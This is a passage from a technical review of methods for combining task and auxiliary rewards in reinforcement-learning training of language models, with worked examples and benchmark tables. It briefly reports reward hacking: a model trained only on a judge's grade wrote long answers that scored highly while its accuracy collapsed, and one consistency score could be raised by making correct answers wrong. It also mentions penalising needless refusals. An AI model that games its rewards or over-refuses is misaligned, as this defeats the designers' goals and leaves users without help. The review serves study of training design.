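The largest improvement over GDPO was at 7 billion parameters, where the constrained model's accuracy was 11.9 percentage points higher, but it also wrote twice as many tokens. The two models may represent different points on the same trade-off between accuracy and length, and GDPO with a smaller length weight might have produced longer and more accurate answers. Girgis and colleagues don't state GDPO's weights or test alternatives.

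The result for the smallest models is more informative because the constrained model and the GDPO model produced answers of nearly the same length, 293 and 297 tokens. The constrained model was 8.3 points more accurate. A difference in how heavily the two methods weighted brevity can't easily explain this gap, although it would take repeated runs to rule out chance.

A constraint on correctness was not enough on its own. With rewards summed before normalisation, the constrained 7-billion-parameter model answered only 73.1% correctly, worse than fixed weights with separate normalisation. The target was 95%, but the learning algorithm did not translate the multipliers into the intended updates.

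Even the better version missed its correctness thresholds on the test problems, though it had met them on the training problems. The thresholds were 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes, and the models reached 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7%. A task floor therefore applies only to the data on which the algorithm measures success, and a designer who needs 90% in use should measure success on separate problems and leave a margin.

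Choosing the thresholds also required some knowledge of the models. Girgis and colleagues set a different threshold for each model size because a small model might be unable to reach a high one. They warn that one impossible constraint can stop progress on the others, and suggest raising thresholds gradually during training.

### Consistent reasoning in Faithful GRPO

In the driving experiment, the rules and the objective often conflicted. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) instead studied auxiliary rewards that might help the task. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, to answer questions about where objects are. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one case, a model trained on the task reward alone reasoned that the answer was "lamp" but then answered "box", which was correct.

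Over 1,000 training steps with only the task reward, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%.

Kancheti and colleagues added three rewards for reasoning quality. A language model judged consistency, which is whether the answer followed from the reasoning. A vision-language model judged semantic grounding by checking each sentence's claims against the image. The third reward measured how well the boxes the trained model drew around objects matched human annotations. The constrained version maximised the task reward while requiring an average of at least 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for semantic grounding and 0.7 for the boxes.

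They counted consistency and semantic grounding only on correct answers. Otherwise the model could have met these requirements with wrong answers that followed from accurate but irrelevant observations. Suppose one of five responses is correct but inconsistent, and the other four are wrong but consistent. After separate normalisation, the correct response has a task advantage of 1.79 and a consistency advantage of −1.79. These cancel at a multiplier of 1, and at any higher multiplier the update makes the only correct response less likely. The experiment's multipliers started at 1 and could rise to 5. If wrong answers receive no consistency reward, all five responses score zero for consistency, so the task reward alone determines the update.

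This safeguard leaves a smaller loophole. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and 45 of those are consistent, so the consistency score is 75%. The model could raise the score to 100% without any improvement in reasoning by changing its 15 inconsistent correct answers into wrong ones, and only the task reward discourages this.

The next table gives average accuracy on seven spatial-reasoning tests and the share of all responses with inconsistent reasoning. For task-only training, the comparison uses the 26.1% inconsistency rate from the results tables of *Faithful GRPO*, although the paper's abstract gives 24.5%.

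| Training method | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Added rewards, normalised together | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Multiplied rewards, normalised together | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency constraint only, normalised separately | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| All three quality rewards, fixed multipliers, normalised separately | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| All three quality rewards, learned multipliers, normalised separately | 67.2% | 1.7% |

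The plain sum removed more than four fifths of the inconsistency and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. It gave equal weight to correctness, consistency on correct answers and the boxes. Kancheti and colleagues report no other weights, so tuning might have improved this result. The sum and the product also left out semantic grounding, so the comparison with the full method is less exact.

Comparing fixed and learned multipliers is more useful, because both versions used separate normalisation and the same rewards. With every multiplier fixed at 1, the model was 1.2 points more accurate than with task-only training, and only 1.1% of its responses were inconsistent. Learning the multipliers added another 0.8 points of accuracy but raised inconsistency to 1.7%. This may be because a learned multiplier falls once the model meets its threshold, which gives the task reward more influence. Kancheti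 and colleagues conclude that separate normalisation was the main source of the gain.

The extra 0.8 points may also be due to chance. The seven tests range from about 150 to 1,500 questions and count equally in the average, so the average's standard error is roughly 0.8 points. More than half of the full method's gain over task-only training came from one test, MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3%. Task-only training had produced inconsistent reasoning in 57.1% of MindCube responses, so better reasoning may well have helped most there. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other tests.

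The improvement in reasoning is much larger than these uncertainties. The share of accurate claims about the images also rose, from 72.7% to 86.0%, according to a different judge from the one used in training. The comparison of fixed and learned multipliers covers only accuracy and consistency, so it does not show whether learning the multipliers helped raise this share.

### Limits on response length

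Response length is probably the most common auxiliary reward in this literature, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace its fixed weight. *DRPO* (2025) illustrates how a length penalty can go wrong under GRPO. In its example, three of six responses are correct, and after the penalty their rewards are 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong responses get 0. The advantage of the longest correct response drops from about 1 to −0.17. That response still ranks above the wrong ones, but the update now makes it less likely. *SmartThinker* (2026) raises the same objection to fixed length coefficients and proposes a reward that adapts to each question's difficulty for the model.

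*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) compared GRPO with a length penalty against the adaptive method GRPO-λ on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition. At about 94% accuracy, GRPO-λ used around 5,000 tokens and the length penalty around 7,000. As training shortened the responses further, accuracy fell steadily with the penalty but remained stable with GRPO-λ. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy is fairer than comparing only their final results, but each method's results come from successive stages of training rather than from different weights. A smaller penalty might therefore still have given a better trade-off between accuracy and length.

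Other methods use a Lagrange multiplier. *Leash* (2025) and *LACONIC* (2026) both maximise the task reward under a limit on average length. An average limit lets the model write more on hard problems and less on easy ones. In *LACONIC*, a response of L tokens under a budget of B has the cost

(L − B) / B

and the multiplier sets the weight on this cost. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a response of 6,000 tokens has a cost of 0.5, and one of 1,000 tokens has a cost of −0.75, which acts as a bonus. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earns more than a correct one of 6,000 as soon as the multiplier exceeds 0.8. If the budget is too tight, the multiplier can reach such values, because nothing in the constraint protects the task.

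*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) constrains task performance instead. Its method, PALU, requires a minimum level of performance and reduces the length budget as long as the model meets that minimum, so the designer doesn't have to guess how short a good answer can be.

A fixed weight can also shorten responses without lowering accuracy. GDPO did this with a gated length reward in AIME tests by Liu and colleagues.

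### How well the researchers tuned the fixed weights

The result of comparing a constraint with a fixed weight depends on how much effort went into choosing each one. The table lists what the researchers tried.

| Experiment | Fixed-weight baselines | Choices for the constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Seven values of one weight | A limit on average harm |
| Girgis and colleagues, driving | Two sets of four weights, each with two kinds of normalisation | Three thresholds, all 99% |
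| Girgis and colleagues, maths | GDPO, weights not stated | A correctness threshold for each model size, and two thresholds of 99% |
| Kancheti and colleagues | One sum, one product and one set of fixed multipliers | Three thresholds, starting multipliers of 1 and a cap of 5 |

Only Dai and colleagues varied a weight over a wide range. None of these experiments included as thorough a search for the best fixed weights as a designer with enough computing power could run.

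Computing time explains some of this. Each driving run took nearly 20 hours on eight processors, or about 160 processor-hours. Four weights that sum to 1 leave three free choices, so testing five values of each would take 125 runs and 20,000 processor-hours. Most designers could not run that search either, so the results with two reasonable guesses may be close to what they would get in practice. The maths runs took under three hours on eight processors. Testing ten length weights for one model would have taken fewer than 240 processor-hours, so a sweep was feasible there and would have made the comparison with GDPO much stronger.

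The constrained baselines were not always well tuned either. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest accuracy of all methods on GSM8K at 7 billion parameters, but at 3 billion it answered only 64.2% of questions correctly and averaged 753 tokens per answer. Its answers were shorter at the other two sizes, so the 3-billion run probably went wrong for reasons unrelated to its constraints.

These experiments give good evidence that a constraint can avoid the large losses caused by a poorly chosen weight, if the algorithm normalises the rewards separately. They give much less evidence that a constraint works better than the best fixed weight. In the closest test of this, by Kancheti and colleagues, fixed multipliers of 1 came within a point of the learned multipliers on both measures, although the fixed values had not been tuned.

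## Language-model experiments with rules that put the task first

A learned multiplier protects average task success using a threshold that the designer has to choose. Several recent methods avoid this threshold by putting the task first when scoring each response, so that a short wrong answer can't outrank a long correct one. They differ in whether the auxiliary reward still decides between two correct answers.

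### Gating and its two gaps

The simplest of these rules is a gate that gives failed responses no auxiliary reward. If correctness is worth 1 or 0, every correct answer has a higher total than every wrong one, whatever positive weight the auxiliary reward has. Multiplying the rewards, as in Kancheti and colleagues' product and the NAVSIM score, works similarly. Leng and colleagues use a softer gate for task rewards with intermediate values. It applies when the task reward is below one half, so a program that passes 20% of its tests can earn at most 0.2 for length, however short it is.

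A strict gate gives all failed responses the same reward, whether the agent made two tool calls or ten. Yuan and colleagues object that this throws away useful information. Whether the loss matters depends on the auxiliary reward. Failed attempts with fewer calls do save money, but when the auxiliary reward is for brevity, the gate is meant to prevent shorter wrong answers.

The other gap appears when every response in a group succeeds, because the auxiliary reward alone then determines their order. This is how a correct answer with a shortfall of 0.01 could score −2.47 in the earlier example.

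### A rule that keeps the sign of the task advantage

Yuan and colleagues replace the gate with a rule for combining advantages, called Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO). It first normalises the task advantage A_T and the auxiliary advantage A_X separately. If they have the same sign, or if either is zero, it adds them:

A = A_T + α · A_X

If they have opposite signs, it shrinks the task advantage instead:

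A = A_T · (1 − tanh(α · |A_X| / |A_T|))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows but never reaches 1, so the factor in brackets is always positive. A conflicting auxiliary can therefore bring the task advantage close to zero but can't reverse its sign.

In the earlier example of a priority inversion, a wrong answer had a task advantage of −0.25 and a weighted auxiliary advantage of +0.50. Under the new rule, the ratio is 2, tanh(2) is 0.964, and the result is −0.25 × 0.036 = −0.009. The update no longer encourages the wrong answer, but barely discourages it. If the weighted auxiliary advantage is only +0.05, the result is −0.20, the same as with addition.

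The rule then normalises the combined advantages within the group, which can reverse much of the reduction caused by the conflict. Suppose one of four responses is correct but over the length limit, and the other three are within the limit but wrong. If each requirement earns one point, all four responses score 1, so ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. The new rule gives 0.36 to the correct response and −0.12 to each wrong one, and normalisation turns these into 1.5 and −0.5, the same advantages that correctness alone would have produced.

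The guarantee covers only groups that contain both better and worse task results. If all the responses are correct, every task advantage is zero and the formula reduces to α · A_X, so the auxiliary reward alone determines how the responses are ranked. The same happens if all the responses are wrong, though a gate would have prevented it in that case.

### Accuracy and length under the new rule

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 8,000 tokens. They then tested the models on six sets of problems. The middle columns of the table use one deterministic answer per problem, and the last two use five sampled answers. In each pair, the first figure is average accuracy and the second is the share of answers within the token limit.

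| Training | Accuracy, one answer | Within limit | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 52.3% | 97.7% |
| New rule with GRPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |
| PPO | 43.6% | 76.9% | 50.1% | 95.1% |
| New rule with PPO | 56.6% | 80.3% | 59.1% | 83.4% |

The new rule gave the highest accuracy with both algorithms, whether answers were deterministic or sampled. It also kept the most responses within the limit with deterministic answers, but GRPO and GDPO did so more often with sampled ones.

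The average also depends heavily on a few problems. The AIME tests for 2024 and 2025 have 30 problems each. On AIME 2024, GRPO scores 46.7% and the new rule scores 70.0%, a difference of seven problems. With sampled answers, the two AIME sets account for about 80% of the new rule's lead over GRPO. On the two largest sets, which have 500 and 674 problems, the lead is less than two percentage points.

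On AIME, the model trained with the new rule also wrote longer answers. About 77% of its sampled answers stayed within the limit, compared with more than 90% for GRPO. A smaller length weight might therefore have given GRPO some of the same benefit. Yuan and colleagues found that varying α under ordinary addition did not reliably control the priority, while their rule kept higher accuracy across the values they tried.

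The comparison does not include a gated reward. Yuan and colleagues describe GDPO as a gating method, but their definition of the length reward also gives it to wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding only a gate raised GDPO's AIME accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, so the new rule's advantage might be smaller against a gated version of GDPO.

The tool-use experiment has a larger test, with 2,700 questions from 18 environments. Some questions need a tool, and others the model can answer by itself. The auxiliary reward for N calls was

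max(0, 1 − N / (B + 1))

where the budget B was 1 for single-step questions and 3 for multi-step ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Calls per question | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 1.40 | 75.7% |
| GRPO | 87.7% | 0.33 | 82.2% |
| GDPO | 86.9% | 0.25 | 76.9% |
| New rule with GRPO | 89.9% | 0.33 | 84.9% |

GRPO and the new rule made the same number of calls, so extra calls can't explain the gain of 2.2 percentage points. GDPO made the fewest calls but did much worse on the hard questions, where a call is more often necessary. With PPO, the new rule raised accuracy from 86.3% to 88.9% and calls from 0.37 to 0.56, so that gain may partly reflect a different balance between the two rewards.

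PPO needs an extra step because it estimates a separate advantage for every token. The two rewards can agree at one token and conflict at the next, so Yuan and colleagues apply their rule token by token. A second output on the value network estimates future auxiliary reward separately. In a component test on maths, this second output alone raised accuracy from 54.5% to 55.7%, and adding the rule raised it to 61.1%, so most of the gain came from the rule.

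### CONCUR's two constraints

CONCUR, Leng and colleagues' method, keeps the soft gate and then corrects the auxiliary scores within each group. Its order constraint prevents a response with a higher task reward from having a lower auxiliary score. Its ceiling constraint requires all responses with the maximum task reward to have the same auxiliary score. CONCUR adjusts the standardised auxiliary scores to satisfy both constraints with the smallest possible sum of squared changes.

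In an invented example with four programs, R4 would earn the full 1.0 for length, but the gate caps its length score at 0.2 because it passes only 20% of its tests.

| Response | Tests passed | Gated length score | Standardised | After averaging | After pooling | GDPO total | CONCUR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 100% | 0.4 | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| R2 | 100% | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
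| R3 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| R4 | 20% | 0.2 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −2.55 | −2.55 |

R1 and R2 both pass every test, so CONCUR first replaces their length scores with their average, which is zero. R3 now has a higher length score than these two better programs, so CONCUR replaces all three scores with their average, 1.10/3 = 0.37. R4's score is already the lowest, so it doesn't change.

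Each total is the standardised task score plus the length score, both with a weight of 1. GDPO, which leaves the length scores unchanged, ranks R3 first although it fails a fifth of the tests. CONCUR ties the two perfect programs for first place. With the order constraint alone, R1 and R3 would each get a length score of 0.27 and R2 would keep its 0.55, so the shorter perfect program would still rank higher.

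Correctness on maths problems is binary, so only the ceiling constraint affects the total reward. The order constraint changes nothing because the gate already gives wrong answers a length score of zero. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the total is the standardised task score multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. In a group where every answer is correct, every total is zero. Brevity can therefore widen the gap in total reward between correct and wrong answers, but it can't favour one correct answer over another.

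### Results on 15 benchmarks

Leng and colleagues used CONCUR to train the same three models on the same four kinds of task as in their comparison of weights. Each task had a length reward, and writing also had a score from a reward model. They compared CONCUR with seven other ways of computing advantages, including GRPO and GDPO, on 15 benchmarks. The table compares GDPO with three alternatives. The last row for each model gives the average over the 15 benchmarks.

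| Model | Tests | GDPO | Auxiliaries dropped | Order constraint only | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 41.3 | 49.2 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Writing | 62.3 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | All 15 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 46.6 | 55.5 | 47.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Writing | 66.2 | 61.6 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | All 15 | 58.4 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
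| OLMo-3-7B | Maths | 50.2 | 59.4 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Writing | 58.6 | 49.9 | 64.0 | 61.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | All 15 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 59.1 |

CONCUR with both constraints had a higher overall average than all seven rivals on each of the three models, where the best rivals averaged 54.7, 58.4 and 56.7. Dropping the auxiliary rewards raised maths scores by more than seven points. CONCUR achieved most of that gain, whereas halving the rewards' weight achieved little of it. CONCUR also beat GDPO on writing, where dropping the auxiliary rewards lowered scores by more than four points.

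The order constraint produced the writing gains, and the ceiling constraint produced the maths gains. On maths groups, the order constraint computes the same scores as GDPO before batch normalisation. The maths results in those two columns still differ by about a point, which gives a rough idea of how much results can vary for other reasons, such as changes in the rest of the training mixture.

On writing tasks, both auxiliary rewards often disagreed with the task reward, which was a judge model's score on a list of criteria. By the end of GDPO training on Qwen3-4B, the order constraint would have removed 60% of the squared variation in the length reward and 51% of that in the reward model's score. These figures don't mean that the rewards opposed the criteria, because Leng and colleagues calculate that an entirely unrelated auxiliary reward would lose about 75% in groups of eight.

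Alongside the maths gain, the average length score of correct maths answers fell during training on Qwen3-4B, a drawback that the benchmarks don't measure. CONCUR doesn't favour the shorter of two correct maths answers. The score fell further when Leng and colleagues dropped the auxiliary rewards. CONCUR would therefore do little for a designer who mainly wants concise maths solutions.

The results also vary by model and judge. On OLMo-3-7B, training without the auxiliary rewards gave better maths and programming scores than CONCUR. When a second judge from another model family scored the writing, CONCUR beat GDPO by 0.9 to 5.6 points, but on OLMo-3-7B five of the seven other methods scored higher than CONCUR.

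An adaptive version, CONCUR-A, lifts the ceiling constraint when an auxiliary reward has so far agreed with the task reward more often than it has disagreed among passing responses. Its overall averages were within a point of the default's. On Qwen3-8B, the length reward for programming agreed with the task reward only slightly more often than it disagreed, but CONCUR-A lifted the constraint at almost every step and scored 2.4 points lower on programming than the default.

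Leng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one mixture of tasks, four length rewards, one reward model and one intermediate weight. They also note that the order constraint has no slack, which is wrong if the designer would accept a tiny loss on the task. On writing tasks, the constraint makes the auxiliary rewards follow a judge that may have its own biases.

### Whether the auxiliary should rank correct answers

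*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the auxiliary reward in the way that CONCUR prevents on maths. It gives every response an advantage for correctness, then adds a second advantage based on the quality of its reasoning. It normalises the second advantage among the correct responses only and sets it to zero for wrong ones. The method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization, has the same abbreviation as Yuan and colleagues' method but uses a different rule.

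A group of four shows how the designs of Tan and Leng differ. Suppose two answers are correct, and after gating, the auxiliary rewards are 1 and 0 for the correct answers and 0 for both wrong ones. The standardised scores are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. They split into two parts:

(1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) + (1, −1, 0, 0)

CONCUR keeps the part that separates correct from wrong answers, while Tan and colleagues rescale and keep the part that separates the two correct answers. Leng and colleagues prove that this holds for any mixed group with binary correctness, so each method discards the part the other keeps.

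The argument for ranking correct answers is that a model otherwise learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%. With the reasoning reward, the zero-advantage share stayed near 44% and accuracy reached 51.3%. Across five combinations of model and algorithm, the method scored higher in 28 of 30 benchmark comparisons, with scores averaged over three random seeds.

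But in Leng and colleagues' experiments, the same rule scored lowest in maths of the seven rivals on every model, between 2.2 and 5.1 points below GDPO. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different auxiliary rewards. Tan and colleagues used a language model to grade the reasoning as fatally flawed, largely correct or fully correct. Its grades matched the majority vote of three people on 94.6% of the correct answers in a sample. Leng and colleagues used a length reward instead, which is a much weaker indication of whether a solution is sound.

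A control experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the reasoning grades with a length-based signal and kept everything else the same. Accuracy briefly reached 47.0%, then fell to 40.5%, whereas a matched run with the reasoning grades ended at 49.7%. Random grades did worse than ordinary GRPO. The experiment shows that ranking correct answers helps only if the ranking is informative. It does not directly test a brevity reward, because the length signal seems to have favoured longer answers.

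Even a good reasoning grade failed when Tan and colleagues used it as the only reward. The model learned to write long answers that the judge scored highly, and its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 training steps while the reward rose to its maximum. Multiplying the grade by correctness prevented the collapse, but the resulting model scored only 46.7% on OlympiadBench, barely above one trained on correctness alone.

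Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, also rank correct answers, and they do it by length. Their length reward is 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. They centre it among the correct answers, so wrong answers get no length signal. They then compute a separate gradient, or direction of parameter change, for each reward. When the length gradient g_X points against the correctness gradient g_T, they remove the opposing part:

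g_X − (g_T · g_X / |g_T|²) · g_T

and add what remains to g_T. This is similar to the projection in Tercan and Prabhu's lexicographic algorithm. When the gradients don't conflict, the method moves their sizes closer together, so that one doesn't swamp the other. For example, it can move a ratio of 9 to 1 part of the way towards 3 to 1. This can increase the influence of the length reward, so correctness has priority only when the two conflict.

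Fang and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Over three training runs, their method averaged 66.7%, 1.1 percentage points above the untrained model, with 19% fewer tokens. GRPO, GDPO and a third method lowered accuracy to between 59.35% and 60.69%. A reward can therefore rank correct answers by length without reducing accuracy, at least if it ignores differences below a fixed limit.

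The rivals also wrote much shorter answers, averaging as few as 1,392 tokens compared with 2,554 for Fang and colleagues' method. When Fang and colleagues combined accuracy and length in one measure covering three token limits, their method had only a small lead, scoring 0.523 against 0.513 for the best rival. The method also differs from its rivals in several ways. The projection accounted for 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, so restricting the length signal to correct answers may have contributed much of the rest.

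### The right order can still produce a worse policy

Ranking correct answers above wrong ones in every group doesn't guarantee that an update raises task success. An update changes the model's general habits, such as how much it writes, and correct answers can strengthen a habit more than wrong answers weaken it.

Suppose a model gives five long and five short answers to a problem, and three of the long answers and two of the short ones are correct. The table gives the advantages under several rules, with weights of 1 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for a short answer. The last two columns give the average advantage over all five answers of each length. All values are before any final normalisation.

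| Rule | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Average, short | Average, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| GDPO with a gate | 2.85 | 0.47 | −1.42 | −1.42 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1.90 | 0.23 | −0.23 | −1.90 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| Tan and colleagues | 2.04 | 0.22 | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
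| CONCUR | 1.42 | 1.42 | −1.42 | −1.42 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Every rule ranks all correct answers above all wrong ones. But with the gate and with the rules of Yuan and Tan, short answers have the higher average advantage, so the update makes them more likely. If short answers keep succeeding 40% of the time, the overall success rate falls from 50% towards 40%. The declared weight still matters, because with the gate any weight below 0.4 would favour long answers again.

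CONCUR avoids the problem in this group because its scores are proportional to those for correctness alone, but it doesn't avoid the problem in general. With a graded task reward, the auxiliary reward can still enlarge some differences between responses more than others. Groups also share the same network, so a model that learns to write briefly on one task may do so on another where it needs more steps. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their method constrains how responses in a group receive credit, not the expected task reward after the update.

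Fang and colleagues' projection comes closer to protecting the policy because it compares the directions in which the two rewards would change the whole network. When the gradients conflict, the combined direction increases the correctness objective at the same initial rate as the correctness gradient alone. But this holds only for a very small step on the sampled batch, and the optimiser changes the direction again before applying it. None of these methods checks whether task success has risen after an update, so designers still have to measure it during training.

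## What published training recipes do

The experiments above compared reward rules on research models. Technical reports describe how companies trained models they later released, although some omit the reward formula.

### Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1

Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models from early 2025. Leng and colleagues list Kimi k1.5 among the designs that use a gate, and Yuan and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of simply adding the rewards.

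DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, with rewards for correct answers and for the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's output was hard to read and mixed languages, because the underlying model had learned from text in several languages. An accuracy reward doesn't discourage this mixing, since reasoning that switches between English and Chinese can still reach the right answer. DeepSeek therefore added an auxiliary reward for language consistency in R1's reasoning stage.

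DeepSeek also used some rewards at different stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a reasoning stage that used only rule-based rewards, for accuracy, format and language consistency. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models in this stage because a model in a long training run can learn to exploit their errors. It added neural reward models in a later stage that covered all kinds of requests, once the model could reason well.

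### A weighted sum with published coefficients

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives much more detail. MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* announces a public preview. The company first trained three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. All three share the same basic reward:

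R = task reward + 0.5 · language reward − 0.25 · length penalty

The language reward is max(0, 1 − 0.005n), where n is the number of non-English words in the model's reasoning. The length penalty for a response of L tokens is

ρ · L / L_max

where L_max is the longest response allowed and ρ is the pass rate, the share of sampled responses that solve the problem. GRPO then normalises the total within each group of responses.

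If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, these coefficients are small enough that any correct answer outscores any wrong one. Microsoft AI trains only on problems with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.8, so the length penalty can subtract at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The lowest-scoring correct answer, which has the maximum length and 200 or more non-English words, still totals 0.80, compared with 0.50 for the highest-scoring wrong answer.

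Multiplying the penalty by the pass rate also removes the incentive to give up on hard problems. With a plain penalty of 0.25 · L / L_max, a full-length attempt is penalized by 0.25, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 25%. In Microsoft AI's version, an attempt with a 10% chance of success is penalized by at most 0.025 and earns 0.10 on average. Attempting the problem is better than giving up at any pass rate above zero.

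The upper limit of 0.8 on the pass rate also prevents the problem in *DRPO*'s example, where a long correct answer scored below the group's average. If all the responses are in English, a correct answer's total exceeds the group's average by

1 − ρ − 0.25ρ · (its length − average length)

with both lengths given as fractions of L_max. The last term can never exceed 0.25ρ, so the result stays positive for pass rates up to 1/1.25, which is exactly 0.8. Microsoft AI gives a different reason for the limit, namely that groups in which almost every response is correct provide little to learn from. Removing those groups also removes the cases in which length alone would rank the responses.

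Normalisation still changes the length penalty's influence from problem to problem. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 0.2 · L_max, the penalty's effective weight relative to the task reward is 0.10 at a pass rate of 0.8 and 0.017 at a pass rate of 0.1. The penalty therefore counts about six times as much on the easiest problems as on the hardest, which fits the stated aim of cutting redundant reasoning on easy problems and allowing long exploration on hard ones.

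The language reward is more likely to interfere with the task. At a pass rate of 0.1, and ignoring length, a wrong answer written entirely in English scores above the group's average if the responses average more than 40 non-English words. The update then makes that wrong answer more likely, although every correct answer still scores higher. Microsoft AI accepted some of this interference because mixed-language reasoning coincided with numerical discrepancies that destabilised training. The language reward therefore serves partly to keep training on the task going.

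### A length penalty that fades out

Microsoft AI raised the maximum response length, L_max, from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and finally 128,000. The coefficient stayed at 0.25 through the 64,000-token stage, but the penalty on a response of a given length shrank because L_max grew. A response of 6,000 tokens to a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 loses 0.094 at the first stage and 0.012 at the fourth. Microsoft AI removed the penalty at the 128,000-token stage.

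This schedule reverses the one that worked for Freitag and colleagues' robot arms, which learned the task first and faced the auxiliary penalties later. Microsoft AI started with a model that had never been trained on reasoning traces, and short limits saved computing time while it was still weak. The schedule suits developers who want to save computing time early in training and reach the highest possible accuracy at the end. It is less suitable for concise answers, since nothing in the last stage's reward encourages them.

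Microsoft AI doesn't compare 0.25 with other coefficients when describing its reward, but it does report two comparisons with alternatives to auxiliary rewards. In one, top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens while the model writes, was about as effective as the language reward at preventing isolated foreign words.

The other comparison concerns entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. A common way to keep a model exploring is to add an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient. Microsoft AI found that this worked less well than a controller with a target entropy of 0.3. GRPO limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, and the controller adjusts that limit. The limit starts at 2.5 times the old probability. It rises by 0.25 after each step in which entropy is below the target, to a maximum of 5 times, and falls by 0.25 when entropy is above the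 target.

The controller works like the update rule for a Lagrange multiplier, because a correction accumulates as long as the model misses a target. However, it adjusts the size of the updates rather than the weight of a reward, so it isn't constrained training in the sense used so far.

### Strict priority for instructions

Microsoft AI trained its helpfulness and safety specialist model on scores from a reward model of human preferences, from AI judges and from programs that check explicit instructions such as a word limit. It needed rules beyond a simple sum because the scores have different scales and their spread varies from prompt to prompt.

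On prompts that test instruction following, Microsoft AI used what it calls lexicographic reward shaping, citing Skalse and colleagues for the idea. Instruction following takes priority over general quality, and a lower-priority reward becomes active only when all responses in a group have the same score on the higher-priority rewards.

Microsoft AI's rule is stricter than ranking the responses lexicographically. If seven of eight responses keep to a word limit and one doesn't, a lexicographic ranking would still order the seven by quality, whereas under this rule quality has no influence on that group.

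Complete ties are rare in large groups. Microsoft AI typically sampled 128 responses to a prompt. If each response has a 99% chance of following the instruction, all 128 follow it in 28% of groups. At 95%, this happens in about one group in 700. For instructions that a program can't check, Microsoft AI averages several scores from an AI judge for each response, which makes exact ties rarer still. The quality reward may therefore have had little influence on many of these prompts, as happens under strict priority without slack when estimates are noisy. As described, the rule would also rank responses by quality when they all break the instruction in the same way.

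### A gate for safety

Safety prompts used a gate instead. If a judge found that a response violated the safety policy, the response received the minimum reward, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, it received a weighted mixture of the judges' scores and the reward model's score.

Microsoft AI considered a weighted average insufficient because the reward model did not reliably give low scores to responses that violated the policy. In an audit of training responses, it gave 87.8% of the violating responses at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. It had been trained on human preferences for well-written, helpful answers, which contained little information about this policy. A large enough safety weight could have overridden those scores, but Microsoft AI would have had to find that weight and recheck it whenever the reward model changed.

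The gate keeps the pursuit of helpfulness from compromising safety, but it doesn't protect helpfulness, because a refusal passes easily even when the request is harmless. To correct this, Microsoft AI includes in the weighted mixture a score that penalises a response for refusing more than the prompt requires. It also trained on prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. If helping the user is the task and safety the auxiliary, this recipe deliberately gives priority to the auxiliary.

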